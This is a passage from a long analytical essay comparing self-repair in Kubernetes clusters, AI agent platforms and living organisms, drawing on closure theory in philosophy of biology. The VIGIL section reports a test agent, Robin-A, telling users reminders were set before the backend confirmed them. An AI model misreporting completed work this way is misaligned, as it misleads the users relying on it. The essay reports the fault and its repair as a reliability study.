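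In version 0.9, Talos moved the loop into the operating system, where a controller generates the static Pod files from a separate configuration and keeps them up to date. The control plane still benefits from reconciliation, but it no longer has to be running for its own repair to begin. Sidero Labs was promoting its product when it called the new version "rock-solid", and it gave no failure rates for either design. Its account of the earlier design's problems is more credible, since it had chosen that design itself and bootkube's own guide describes many of the same weaknesses. The project archived bootkube's code in July 2021, according to Kubernetes' *Bootkube*. Self-hosting remains on the official list of ways to deploy a control plane.

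### Clusters that manage their own machines

Cluster API, another Kubernetes project, applies reconciliation to machines. Someone declares how many machines a cluster should have, and its controllers add or remove machines through an infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company. These controllers run in a management cluster, which usually manages other clusters but can also manage itself.

Once again, something else has to start it. Lowe (2020) describes using a temporary bootstrap cluster to create a longer-lived one. The procedure in Cluster API's *clusterctl move* then hands over control:

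1. An administrator creates the temporary cluster and installs the Cluster API controllers in it.
2. Those controllers create the permanent cluster.
3. The administrator installs the controllers in the permanent cluster and moves the records describing its machines there.
4. The administrator deletes the temporary cluster.

During the handover, two sets of controllers must not manage the same machines at the same time. D2iQ's *Pre-provisioned make Cluster Self-managed*, a vendor's guide, explains that its tool pauses reconciliation in the old cluster before creating the records in the new one.

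A self-managing cluster can replace node 3 from the earlier example. Controllers on a surviving node request another machine, which comes with its own operating system and kubelet and can then run the controllers' Pods. The project still documents this arrangement, unlike kubeadm's self-hosting option. The control plane does not have to run as ordinary Pods, so the cluster can keep the static files that make restarts on a single machine dependable.

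### After a full power loss

When power returns to an ordinary cluster, the hardware loads the operating system, systemd starts the kubelet, and the kubelet reads the static files and starts the control plane. etcd reads its data from disk, and the controllers begin comparing the desired state with what is running. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the cluster can restart without a person repairing it if the disks are intact.

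A purely self-hosted cluster has no such first step. Its API server, scheduler and controller manager can replace lost copies of one another while enough of them are running, but a power cut stops them all at once. The desired state may survive on disk, but it cannot restart them. The checkpointer gets round this by giving the kubelet a static file, which temporarily replaces the loop with a sequence that starts in the host. A self-managing Cluster API cluster has the same problem with its machines. If all of them are permanently lost, no controller is left to order new ones, and someone has to create another bootstrap cluster.

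The risk of failing together does not rule out closure here, just as it does not for heart and the Erlang runtime. But it does make the self-hosted cluster, which has a loop in the repair of its control plane, worse at recovering from a total failure than the ordinary cluster, which has no such loop.

### Where the arrows form loops

Leader election does not create a loop in the repair graph, because a new leader replaces the old one's work and not the old one itself. Nor does the constant exchange of status reports and corrections, which is feedback. The self-hosted control plane does contain a real loop:

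controller manager → scheduler → controller manager

The controller manager creates the record for a replacement scheduler, and the scheduler finds a node for a replacement controller manager. The API server handles both records, and the other two components help to replace it.

Closure requires direct dependence, which is harder to establish. The kubelet carries out the last step in starting every Pod, and it lies outside this loop because systemd normally restarts it. But a component only has to directly determine one feature that another needs, as messenger RNA determines the number of copies of an enzyme. Similarly, the controller manager determines how many schedulers there should be, and the scheduler determines where each controller manager runs. If number and location count as features that these components need, the loop meets the condition.

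Whether the closure is strict depends on what counts as a member. If all the schedulers count as one member, and likewise the API servers and the controller managers, the set of three is strictly closed, because splitting it would leave one member alone and closure requires at least two. If each copy counts separately and there are two of each, the set can be split into closed pairs, since each scheduler can place the other's replacement and the members of the other pairs can support each other similarly. The set then has overall closure but not strict closure.

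A self-managing Cluster API cluster contains a different loop:

machine → Cluster API controllers → machine

Here the kubelet is inside the loop because it comes with each new machine. Each machine can run the controllers, which can order a replacement for any machine as long as they are still running on another. The infrastructure provider remains outside the loop. It owns the hardware and builds each machine that the cluster orders.

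## How agent platforms restart and repair AI agents

When a Kubernetes Pod fails, a new one can usually take its place because the Pods in a ReplicaSet are interchangeable. An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions the model outputs, such as editing a file or sending an email, and passes the results back to the model. Agents are harder to replace than Pods. If an agent has spent three weeks managing a project, a new copy of the program lacks the project's history, the plan and any scheduled reminders.

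### What has to survive a restart

The model usually runs on a provider's machines, and the agent's program calls it over a network. A crash in the program therefore leaves the model untouched, and restarting the program doesn't restart the model. Nor does the model normally carry anything over from one call to the next, so the program has to send it the relevant history each time. What continues from one run of an agent to the next is a set of records:

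- stored state, such as past messages, the current plan and the results of finished steps;
- instructions, meaning the agent's code and the prompt that tells the model how to behave;
- a schedule of when the program should next run; and
- an address at which people and other programs can reach the agent.

According to Kubernetes (2026), an agent typically runs as a single isolated copy, keeps its own state and sits idle between short bursts of work. A ReplicaSet is a poor fit for this kind of workload.

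### Waking and hibernating

Cloudflare, a company that runs other people's programs on its own network, built its agent platform around the idle time. In the words of Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, an agent there "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Each agent has a name, which serves as its address, and a small database of its own. Its life follows a cycle:

1. Something arrives for the agent. It may be a web request, a connection from a user, a call from another program, an email, or an alarm that the agent set earlier.
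2. The platform starts the agent's program, which loads the stored state and handles the event.
3. If nothing else happens for about two minutes, the platform removes the program from memory. Cloudflare calls this hibernation.
4. The database stays on disk, and the next event starts the cycle again.

Hibernation saves money because if 10,000 agents are each active 1 per cent of the time, only about 100 have to run at any moment. It also lets an agent wait for slow work. For a 20-minute software test, for example, the agent stores the job's number, gives the testing service an address for sending the result, and hibernates until the result wakes it.

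The platform can also stop an agent in the middle of its work, which Cloudflare calls eviction. Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers* gives three causes. An agent may be evicted if it goes 70 to 140 seconds without an incoming request or open connection, even while it is waiting for a slow model, or if a task started by an alarm runs past 15 minutes. Software updates and restarts also evict agents once or twice a day, at unpredictable times. An agent that stayed busy for three months would be evicted roughly 90 to 180 times for this last reason, even if its own code never failed.

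An evicted agent keeps its saved state, database tables, scheduled alarms and checkpoints, but loses variables held only in memory, timers inside the program and unanswered requests.

### Recovering from a checkpoint

To make interrupted work recoverable, a programmer wraps it in what Cloudflare calls a fiber:

1. Before the work starts, Cloudflare's library writes a row in the agent's database. It also sets off an alarm every 30 seconds to prevent eviction for inactivity.
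2. As the work proceeds, the programmer's code calls `stash()` to save a checkpoint. Each checkpoint replaces the last, so it must contain everything needed to continue.
3. When the work finishes, the library deletes the row.
4. If an eviction interrupts the work, the row remains. The next time the agent starts, the library finds the row and calls a recovery function with the fiber's name and last checkpoint.

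The code that was running no longer exists in memory, and the library does not replay it. The programmer has to write the recovery function and decide whether it should start over, continue, notify someone or do nothing. The default function only logs a warning and deletes the row. If a recovery function keeps failing, the library tries it again at each check for 24 hours and then discards the row. An error in the work itself does not trigger recovery, because the library deletes the row and passes the error on. In Erlang, by contrast, such an error is the normal reason for a supervisor to restart a process.

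In Cloudflare's example, a project-manager agent saves one checkpoint after gathering materials for a task and another after a second agent has done the task. If an eviction comes after the second checkpoint, recovery only has to mark the task as complete. If it comes between the two checkpoints, the example code restarts the whole task and gathers the materials again, even though the first checkpoint already holds them. An eviction just after the second agent finishes but before the second checkpoint would make the agents do the task twice.

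The program must also rebuild the context the model needs for its next decision. It can resend the whole stored conversation, which is simple but expensive, or send a short summary that it saved before hibernating. Cloudflare considers a structured plan the most robust option, because "step 3 of 7, and the test result has just arrived" is enough for the model to continue. The model normally wrote that plan, so the platform is partly restoring the agent's own earlier work.

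This puts a small loop in the repair graph, although Cloudflare does not describe it in these terms:

run → stored plan and alarm → next run

Each run can store the alarm that starts the next one, much as heart and the Erlang runtime start each other's successors. But the platform reads the alarm and starts the program, using code the agent did not write. An agent that runs only when email arrives has no such loop.

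### Starting again or resuming

Abnormal, a security company whose agents investigate suspicious emails, has used both methods of recovery. Its earlier system used Kafka, which passes messages between programs, and each message represented one complete run. If a run failed, the system put its message in a retry queue and the agent began again from the first step. After too many failures, the system moved the message to another queue for someone to investigate. This worked well while runs were short, but as the agents made more calls, each restart repeated more of them.

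The company moved to Temporal, a system that records the progress of each run. Programmers split an agent into a workflow, which decides what happens next, and activities, which call models and other services. The workflow must always make the same decisions given the same history. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the start but supplies the saved result of every completed activity, so it executes only the activities that had not finished.

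A simple model, which is not Abnormal's, shows why the length of a run matters so much. Suppose a run has n steps and each attempt at a step fails independently with probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it makes ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p attempts on average before it finishes. If it repeats only the failed step, it makes n/(1 − p). With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the averages are:

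| Steps in the run | Attempts when starting again | Attempts when resuming |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 173 | 101 |
| 500 | About 15,120 | 505 |

The AI company Anthropic describes a similar change in *Scaling Managed Agents*. The company's first design put three things in one container: the session log, the program that calls the model, and the environment where the agent runs code. When the container failed, the session was lost. The newer design keeps the log outside the container, so if the calling program crashes, a new one can fetch the log and continue from the last event. If the code environment fails, the calling program reports this to the model as a failed tool call. If the model chooses to retry, the platform builds a new environment. The model therefore helps repair its own environment, but only by choosing whether to retry.

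Kubernetes' own support for agents focuses on the code environment. Its *Agent Sandbox* defines a new type of record for a single Pod with a fixed hostname and storage that survives restarts. A custom controller creates, pauses and resumes the Pod. Administrators can keep spare sandboxes ready, since starting a new Pod adds about a second, a noticeable delay for someone waiting on an agent.

A sandbox retains what the administrator saves. Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* shows how to delete a sandbox but keep its disk, then attach the disk to a new sandbox to recover the files. Google also offers snapshots of a running sandbox. According to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*, an agent can resume from a snapshot later, or on another node, without losing progress.

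### Actions the agent has already taken

A controller can delete a surplus Pod, but a duplicate bank transfer is more serious. An agent that crashes after sending a payment but before recording it may send the payment again when it is restored. Banks can guard against this by ignoring a second request with the same reference number, but *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this protection fails when a language model generates the number. Rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the restored agent may produce a different number and the bank would accept a second payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

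*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blind retries with a more careful method, in which the agent treats the outcome as unknown until it has evidence from the outside service. A Kubernetes controller does something similar when it counts the existing Pods before creating more. None of the recovery systems the paper compares removes the need for such a check.

Cloudflare's Think library for building agents takes a simpler precaution. According to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, it marks an interrupted tool call as an error before calling the model again, so that the model does not silently repeat the call. This prevents some duplicates, but the error label may be wrong, since a payment, for example, could have gone through before the interruption.

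### Running without making progress

All these methods deal with a program that has stopped. An agent can also keep running and achieve nothing, and restarting it may not help.

In Cloudflare's project-manager example, each completed step of the plan schedules the next one. If a step fails, the code marks it as failed and schedules nothing, so the plan stalls until something else restarts it. The agent still answers requests and wakes every morning to check deadlines, so it looks healthy from outside.

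According to an unverified log on one small website, a model provider began rejecting an account's requests in late October 2026 because the account had reached its usage cap. Three scheduled jobs failed a total of 182 times over nine days. The scheduler started every run on time, and nobody received an alert. A heartbeat sent at the start of each run would have looked normal throughout, but one sent on completion would have stopped on the first day. Restarting the agents could not have helped, because their code was not at fault. The eventual remedy was an hourly script that calls no model and emails a person after three failures in three hours.

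Retry limits make this kind of failure visible sooner. When a model response stops arriving, Think can treat this as an interruption and try to continue the response. If the provider keeps hanging, the agent runs out of attempts and shows the user a final error message.

An agent that gets answers from its model but keeps repeating steps without making progress is harder to detect. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, describe an IBM system that looks for signs of this while a group of agents works. One of its measures is the share of calls that go to an agent already called during the same task. If the coordinating agent calls pricing, inventory, pricing, shipping and pricing again, two of the five calls are repeats, giving a share of 0.4. The paper acknowledges that repetition can be legitimate. To avoid reacting to brief disturbances, ResonAct intervenes only when a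 problem persists through several checks in a row.

In tests on two sets of agents, each with two small models, ResonAct raised the share of completed tasks by 4.76 to 10.00 percentage points. It also wrongly flagged 42 to 73 per cent of healthy runs. The gains suggest that useful interventions helped more than unnecessary ones hurt, but a detector that flags so many healthy runs is a weak test of whether an agent is making progress.

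### Repair that changes the agent

ResonAct guides the agents it monitors by adding instructions to their prompts, such as telling them to stop using a failing tool. It doesn't restart them. Fixed rules calculate the main measures and detect problems, a language model interprets the evidence, and either a model or a fixed table chooses the remedy. The preview IBM added to its own agent product only detects problems, and Chintada and colleagues plan further tests before letting it intervene for customers.

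In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) restrict repair more tightly. Their system matches each failure to a predefined class and picks from a fixed set of actions, such as correcting a malformed request, fetching newer information or asking a person for help. Limits on attempts, time and cost prevent endless repair. On 100 tasks with deliberately introduced faults, it succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, against 94.5 per cent for simple retries. With only one repair attempt allowed, the gap was wider, with success rates of 94.0 and 85.3 per cent. This is good evidence for matching the remedy to the fault, at least when the designers anticipated that kind of fault.

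Neither system rewrites the agent's code. VIGIL, which Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, presents as a "self-healing" runtime, goes further. It is a second program that reads a task agent's logs and proposes lasting changes to both its prompt and its code. One pass has five steps:

1. VIGIL reads up to 500 recent events, usually from the past day.
2. Fixed rules give each event an emotional label and an intensity from 0 to 1. A delay, for example, becomes "anxiety". The labels are only a scoring system, and Cruz does not claim that VIGIL has feelings.
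3. VIGIL stores the scores and halves their weight every 12 hours, so that recent events count for more.
4. Fixed thresholds sort the results into successes, opportunities and failures. Frustration or anxiety of at least 0.4 counts as a failure.
5. VIGIL writes a new version of one section of the agent's prompt and drafts changes to the code. Its rules forbid any change to the section that defines the agent's core identity.

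In VIGIL, language models help with high-level reasoning and drafting code changes. Fixed code handles scoring, thresholds, the choice of repair strategy and the order of steps. VIGIL saves the code changes as proposals and does not edit the agent's files itself.

Cruz tested VIGIL on Robin-A, an AI agent built for the test that sets reminders. Robin-A was telling users that a reminder was set before the backend had confirmed it. VIGIL proposed waiting for confirmation, retrying failed calls and using one time format. After these changes, premature messages fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell from 97 seconds to 8.

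The first result follows from the repair, since an agent that waits for confirmation can't announce success too early. The second is harder to interpret because, as Cruz reports, the original logs mixed local and universal time, so the calculated delays were unreliable. Some of the improvement may come from correcting the clock readings. The experiment also involved only one agent and didn't compare the repair with another method.

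During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed because one of its functions received two values for the same setting. VIGIL recorded the error, suggested two ways to correct the code and produced a provisional diagnosis from its stored scores. Cruz calls this self-repair and at one point states that it needed no external intervention. But the detailed account describes a manual correction that followed VIGIL's suggestions, after which VIGIL ran again successfully. Someone also has to start each VIGIL pass by hand.

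The repair of VIGIL therefore went through a person:

VIGIL → proposed correction → person → VIGIL

VIGIL found the fault and supplied the remedy, which is more than an Erlang supervisor or a Kubernetes controller does for itself. But the tool would have stayed broken without the person. Robin-A could not have fixed it either, because it supplies VIGIL with logs but repairs none of VIGIL's parts.

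## The argument that the standard of repair comes from outside

Several of the systems described so far contain repair loops. Heart and the Erlang runtime can start each other's successors, and a self-hosted Kubernetes control plane can replace its own schedulers. One can accept that these loops exist and still object to calling them organizational closure, because in software a person outside the system usually decides what counts as a repair. The philosophers and biologists who developed this objection were writing about organisms and machines in general, so applying it to Kubernetes goes beyond what they wrote.

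### Purposes of a system's own

Mossio and Bich take from Kant a division between physical things such as rocks, which have no purpose, artefacts, which get their purposes from a designer or user, and organisms, which have purposes of their own. They call an artefact's purpose extrinsic and an organism's intrinsic. Their case for intrinsic purpose runs as follows:

1. An organism's activity has effects. A beating heart, for example, circulates blood.
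2. Some of these effects help maintain the conditions that the organism needs in order to exist.
3. The organism therefore exists partly because of what it does.
4. Its conditions of existence can then count as its goal. They also give it a norm, because it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist.

This does not require the future to act on the past. Today's heartbeats help keep the heart alive tomorrow.

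On this account, the norm follows from closure. None of the three conditions for closure concerns who sets the standard, so an external standard can't rule out closure by definition and can only be evidence against it. If a closed system must have a standard of its own, and the only standard anyone can find in a piece of software came from its administrator, then the software probably isn't closed.

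Mossio and Bich consider closure outside biology "highly unlikely", but for a different reason. They think only complex chemical structures could channel energy and matter in the way closure requires, and they know of no clear non-living example apart from theoretical and computational models. If someone found or built one, they expect it would be complex enough to sit at the edge of biology, and they would accept that it had purposes of its own. Their view is an estimate about chemistry, so it leaves open how they would classify a data centre.

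They mention computers once, to point out that a computer's components survive when someone takes the machine apart, whereas an organism's parts exist only as long as the organism does. The point about computers is true of hardware but less clearly true of running software. An Erlang worker stops when its supervisor stops, although its code remains on disk.

### Whose goals a machine pursues

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, apply a similar distinction to AI. They define an agent as something that maintains itself and also acts on its surroundings for its own benefit, according to its own goals or norms. They think machines are unlikely ever to become agents in this sense, and that any agency a machine appears to have is "of external origin" and belongs to the people who made it.

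They support this partly by asking who judges whether an AI system's action succeeded, the system or its creator. They also cite the French anatomist Xavier Bichat, who noticed that rocks and planets don't get ill. Illness requires a difference between normal and abnormal that matters to the thing that is ill. By the same reasoning, a crashed Pod is a fault for the person who wanted it running, but it is hard to see how it could be a fault for the Pod. But Soto and Sonnenschein do not prove that the creator must always be the judge. Their conclusion also rests on other differences, such as that organisms come from earlier organisms and make their own material.

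Jaeger (2023) argues more categorically in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm's goals are "ultimately always imposed from outside", whereas nobody needs to impose an organism's most basic goal, which is to go on making itself. This applies even to a large language model, because people gave it the task of completing text, however general that task may be. Jaeger accepts that a program can choose among tasks without human intervention and that algorithms may outperform people at particular tasks. The point about goals is separate from ability, since a program can play chess far better than its programmer and still be playing because the programmer wanted it to.

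The word "ultimately" is a problem here because an organism's goals also have outside causes, since its ancestors and their environment shaped them. If an outside cause were enough to make a goal external, organisms would have no goals of their own either. To separate the two cases, Jaeger must also claim that an organism sustains its goals through its present activity, which brings the argument back to Mossio and Bich.

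### Thermostats and administrators

The official Kubernetes documentation introduces controllers by comparing them to a room thermostat. A person sets the temperature, and the thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the room closer to it. In the same way, a controller brings the cluster closer to "your desired state". A controller can also update the record that configures it, for example by marking a one-off Job as finished. The documentation compares this to a thermostat that turns off a light once the room is warm enough. The update shows that the controller has reached the goal but doesn't change the goal, which a person set.

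Mossio and Bich use mechanisms of this kind to show that a theory of feedback does not distinguish a goal chosen by a designer from one the system must meet to survive. Such a theory defines a mechanism's goal as the range within which it keeps some quantity, so it covers both a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C and a human body that keeps itself at about 37°C. A thermostat set to 5°C works as well as before and is not harmed by the cold room, but a human body that cooled itself to 5°C would die and so stop regulating its temperature.

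IBM made the external standard an explicit part of its autonomic computing programme, named after the part of the nervous system that controls heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. In 2001 the company warned that software was becoming too complex for people to manage. Kephart and Chess (2003) described its proposed remedy as systems that manage themselves "when given high-level objectives from administrators". They hoped that new components would fit in as easily as a new cell does in the human body. But they explained that self-management was meant to free administrators from the details of running and maintaining the system. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart likewise specified that the objectives would come from humans.

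The biological comparison therefore covered how the system would do its work, while administrators still chose the work. A system that invented its own objectives would have defeated the programme's purpose. This division of roles is good evidence of what the designers wanted but weaker evidence about closure, because a system can have an organization its designers never intended.

### Declaring zero copies

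A ReplicaSet shows how completely a repair loop can depend on an external standard. Suppose an administrator asks for three copies of a web server, one crashes for good, and the administrator later changes the number to zero. In both cases, the controller compares the declared number with the number running.

| Copies declared | Copies running | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Nothing |
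| 3 | 2 | Creates one |
| 0 | 3 | Deletes all three |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |

When the specified number of web servers is three, the loop appears to be keeping them alive. If someone changes that number to zero, the same code deletes three healthy servers, and the empty cluster then meets the controller's target just as the full one did. In both cases, the loop is keeping the number of running servers equal to the number specified.

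Organisms also delete healthy parts, so this alone does not distinguish software from them. Human fingers separate before birth because the cells between them die. Cuciniello, discussing the work of the philosopher Philippe Huneman, notes that biologists can explain which cells die only by referring to the whole organism. The body that loses those cells gets working fingers. Deleting the web servers may save the administrator money, but the cluster does not need the servers or the savings.

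A defender of closure could reply that the web servers were never part of the loop. They are products of the cluster that do nothing to maintain it, so removing them can't show what kind of standard the loop itself has. A better test is a self-hosted cluster, where the controller manager runs as ordinary Pods. If an administrator declared zero controller managers, the active copy would remove every copy, including itself. Changing the number back would have no effect, because no controller manager would be left to act on it, and someone would have to recover the cluster by hand.

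This version is a bigger problem for the claim of closure, but biology has a similar case. A cell in the body can receive a signal from other cells and use its own machinery to kill itself. Mossio and Bich still regard both such cells and the organism that contains them as closed. At least in a cell, then, closure is compatible with following an outside instruction to self-destruct. The zero-replica case shows that the web servers' standard is external, but not whether a self-hosted control plane also has a standard of its own.

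### Software that writes its own targets

Some desired states are set by programs rather than administrators. An autoscaler, for example, changes how many copies of something should run, or how many machines a cluster should have. Suppose an administrator tells one to keep average processor use at 50 per cent, with between two and ten copies. Four copies are running at 75 per cent. Spreading the same work over six copies would bring the average down to 4 × 75 ÷ 6 = 50 per cent, so the autoscaler changes the declared number from four to six. The ReplicaSet controller then works towards the number the autoscaler set, which no person chose directly.

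But a person chose the 50 per cent and the limits. Another program could choose the percentage to keep costs below some figure, but then a person would have chosen that figure. Each added program moves the human decision up a level without removing it. As in Rosen's regress of enzymes, the chain ends inside the system only if it loops back. For targets, this would mean that the system kept or changed a target according to whether following it helped the system continue.

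Agent platforms come closer to this, but the ones described earlier don't achieve it. An AI agent may write its own plan, but usually to complete a task that someone gave it. Even VIGIL, which rewrites part of another agent's prompt, works within fixed thresholds and rules.

### No organism chose its genome

Organisms inherit their genomes, so they don't write their own specifications from scratch either. Some influential biologists of the 1960s and 1970s, including François Jacob and Ernst Mayr, described the genome as a program, written by evolution, that sets an organism's goals. On this view, the genome is much like a desired state that an administrator writes and stores in etcd.

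Mossio and Bich reject this view because it credits one part of the organism with what the whole does. Jaeger explains that a cell uses its genes to make enzymes, and needs enzymes to read and copy those genes. The enzymes also have to fold into the right shapes, which they can do only in chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains. The genome therefore guides the making of the cell's other parts and is itself a part that the cell maintains.

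A cluster does some of this for its own record, since etcd can copy the data to new members. But copying preserves bad instructions as well as good ones, so the comparison depends on what happens when the standard is wrong. A genome that leads to a badly formed heart endangers the organism, along with every copy of the genome inside it. If an administrator types 1 where the service needed 10, the controller keeps one Pod running. Customers may have to wait, but the mistake doesn't threaten the existence of the administrator or the controller. This reply follows from Mossio and Bich's account of norms, although they do not discuss specifications of this kind.

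The argument works well for ordinary Pods and less well for self-hosting. In the failed upgrades that Sidero Labs described, the wrong standard endangered the system that followed it. Still, whoever wrote that standard survived and could write another, while an organism with a fatal genome has no one to correct it.

### Whether a designed origin matters

Even if engineers wrote every line of a system and every target it follows, this would count against closure only if closure depended on the system's history. According to one of the main organizational theories of biological function, it does not.

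Many philosophers hold that a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that this explains how the heart came about without describing anything it contributes now. They look at the present organization instead. In their account, a part has a function if and only if

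- it contributes to maintaining the system's organization;
- that organization produces and maintains the part; and
- the system makes several distinct structures, each of which contributes to its maintenance in a different way.

Natural selection often produces parts that meet these conditions, but Mossio and colleagues consider that history irrelevant to whether a part has a function today. A part loses its function when it no longer does anything useful, even if selection once favoured it, and a part that was never selected for can have a function if it meets the conditions now. They leave artefacts for later work but expect a single account to cover both artefacts and organisms.

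If selection is irrelevant, it is hard to see why design should be decisive. Breeders have shaped dairy cows for centuries to produce milk for people, yet a cow can still be ill by a standard of its own. This reply is a stronger objection to Soto and Sonnenschein, who treat descent from earlier organisms as one of the marks of an agent, than to Mossio and Bich, who base the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose on what a system does for its own existence.

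The account also gives a way to sort the parts of a self-hosted cluster, which does make several distinct structures. The results below again assume that starting a Pod counts as producing it.

| Part | Does it help maintain the control plane? | Does the control plane produce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working scheduler | Yes | Yes | Has a function |
| Scheduler that has stopped assigning Pods | No | Yes | Malfunctions |
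| Customer's web server | No | Yes | Has no function in this organization |
| Declared number of schedulers | Yes | No, an administrator writes it | Is useful but has no function |

Mossio and colleagues put oxygen and food in the last category. An animal needs both and makes neither, but it is still organizationally closed. An administrator's instructions could be a similar kind of input.

Unlike oxygen, which doesn't set the standard for breathing well, the declared number sets the controller's standard for how many schedulers are enough. But it may be the wrong number for the cluster. Suppose the administrator declares one scheduler, and the cluster needs two so that one can place the other's replacement when a machine fails. If the cluster is closed, its norm is whatever it needs to continue, so two is correct whatever number the record contains. Yet nothing in the cluster acts on that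 norm, because its controllers read the record and keep one scheduler running until a failure that the cluster cannot survive. An external standard is therefore compatible with closure in principle, but here it replaces the standard that closure would supply.

### Whether closure gives organisms a standard

The argument so far depends on closure supplying a standard, at least in organisms. García-Valdecasas (2021) doubts even this in *On the naturalisation of teleology*. He holds that an activity has a purpose only if something benefits from it. Closure theory describes how an organism's constraints maintain one another, but he thinks closure theorists assume, without showing, that this maintenance is for the organism's benefit.

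García-Valdecasas draws on the philosopher Peter Hacker, who pointed out that one thing can be necessary for another without existing for its sake. Thermostats and sweat glands both regulate temperature by feedback, but Hacker argues that feedback doesn't give either a purpose. The thermostat has a purpose because its designers were aiming at something good, and the sweat glands have one because they benefit the animal. García-Valdecasas adds that hearts are necessary for heart attacks but don't exist to cause them.

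The heart-attack example is easier to answer than the question of who benefits, because a heart attack does nothing to maintain the organism and so fails the first of Mossio and colleagues' conditions. A closure theorist can say that the organism benefits, because its activity keeps it in existence, but García-Valdecasas would reply that a network of mutually supporting constraints need not be an individual that can benefit from anything.

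García-Valdecasas takes his own solution from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who imagined a simple chemical system called an autogen. In an autogen, molecules speed up one another's production, and a by-product of the reaction assembles itself into a shell. The shell encloses the molecules and stops the reaction before it uses up its ingredients. If the shell breaks where fresh ingredients are available, the reaction starts again and builds a new shell. García-Valdecasas argues that the reaction and the shell's assembly hold each other back, that this creates a further constraint that preserves the whole, and that the whole is the beneficiary.

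He expects critics to say that he has assumed the benefit he set out to explain. He answers that he can define the self physically, as the configuration in which the tendencies towards self-repair and self-regulation persist. Closure theorists could use much of that answer by defining the beneficiary as the organization that closure maintains. He insists that their version lacks any built-in tendency to preserve itself, but Mossio and Bich describe organisms as preserving themselves. His objection identifies a step that closure theorists should argue for more fully, but it does not show that they cannot take it. More recently, Cuciniello also partly supports them, finding that closure can ground purpose in natural causes, but only with a narrow view in which an organism's only purpose is to maintain itself physically.

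If García-Valdecasas is right, the argument from external standards is weaker against software. Closure would not give even an organism a standard of its own, so a cluster's lack of one would no longer be evidence that the cluster isn't closed. A self-hosted control plane could be closed and still have only the purposes its administrators gave it.

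## The argument that restarting a part is not producing it

Every software loop described so far, from heart and the Erlang runtime to the self-hosted control plane, amounts to closure only if starting a program counts as producing it. There is a good case that it doesn't, because a crash stops a program but leaves its code on disk, and a restart runs the same code on the same machine. If the constraints are the code and the machine, the crash destroyed no constraint and the restart produced none. The theorists whose ideas support this argument do not discuss restarts, so applying it to Erlang or Kubernetes extends their work.

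### What a restart leaves unchanged

Suppose the Kubernetes scheduler crashes. The kubelet has the operating system load the scheduler's image, the packaged file that contains its code, and five seconds later a new scheduler is running. The image, the operating system and the processor all shape the outcome during those five seconds, and the restart leaves them unchanged, so they meet both of Montévil and Mossio's conditions for being constraints on the restart. The new scheduler depends on all three, but the dependence isn't mutual, because a scheduler assigns Pods to nodes and doesn't maintain any of them.

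A scheduler might take about a hundredth of a second to place a Pod and run for about a month between crashes. Its image might stay the same for about four months, until the next upgrade, and the processor might last about five years. Montévil and Mossio recommend describing a closed system over a period long enough to include its slow repairs. For an adult mammal, this means a large part of its life, so that the description covers the upkeep of its bones. Someone who watches a cluster for a month sees the scheduler crash and come back, but over five years they also see people replace the images and the processors.

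The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has long argued that energy does useful work only when something constrains its release. Kauffman and Roli (2024) illustrate this with a cannon, whose barrel directs an explosion at the ball. Building the barrel also took work. In a living cell, the work done under each constraint builds other constraints. A car's cylinders and pistons turn burning fuel into motion, but that motion doesn't build cylinders or pistons. Kauffman and Roli add, without further argument, that computers do not construct themselves either. When a car stalls, the starter motor gets the engine turning again, but it doesn't produce the engine. If the argument is right, an Erlang supervisor likewise restarts a failed process without producing it.

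Kauffman and Roli describe a set of nine peptides, or short protein chains, that the chemist Gonen Ashkenasy built. Each peptide holds two fragments of another in position until they join. Joining them forms a new chemical bond, whereas a restarted program contains the same instructions as the old one.

### Whether closure is beyond any algorithm

Rubin and colleagues make the more sweeping claim that no algorithm could fully capture organizational closure. An algorithm applies fixed rules to the current state of a system to obtain the next one. In a cell, the components that act as rules, such as enzymes, are themselves products of the activity they govern. Following Rosen, they also hold that the same component can cause a change in one reaction and be raw material in another. If they are right, software would seem to lack closure regardless of what a graph of its repairs shows.

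They use the word "non-computable" in a special sense, however. They accept that computers can simulate many aspects of life. What they deny is that a rule-following procedure could describe exhaustively how a living system produces the conditions of its own existence. They also separate three claims:

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour, so simulation may fail in principle.
- No finite formal system can capture it completely, so a complete theory of it is impossible.
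- Computer models may predict its behaviour correctly and still leave its autonomy unexplained.

Rubin and colleagues associate the first two claims with Rosen and the third mainly with Maturana and Varela. The third is compatible with a perfect simulation.

Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart challenged the first claim in 2009 by publishing a computable expression of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues object that this expression works only if a computation can run forever. They argue that if every computation must finish, checking that all the loops close runs into the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop.

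This objection is weak against software. Rubin and colleagues conclude that closure in living things is like a program that never halts, and a Kubernetes controller is a program of that kind. The halting problem also concerns methods that must work for every program, so a particular finite system can still be easy to check. The elimination procedure that removed every member of the Erlang supervision tree always finishes, because each round either removes a member or ends the search. Rubin and colleagues call their conclusions provisional and do not claim to have settled the dispute over Rosen.

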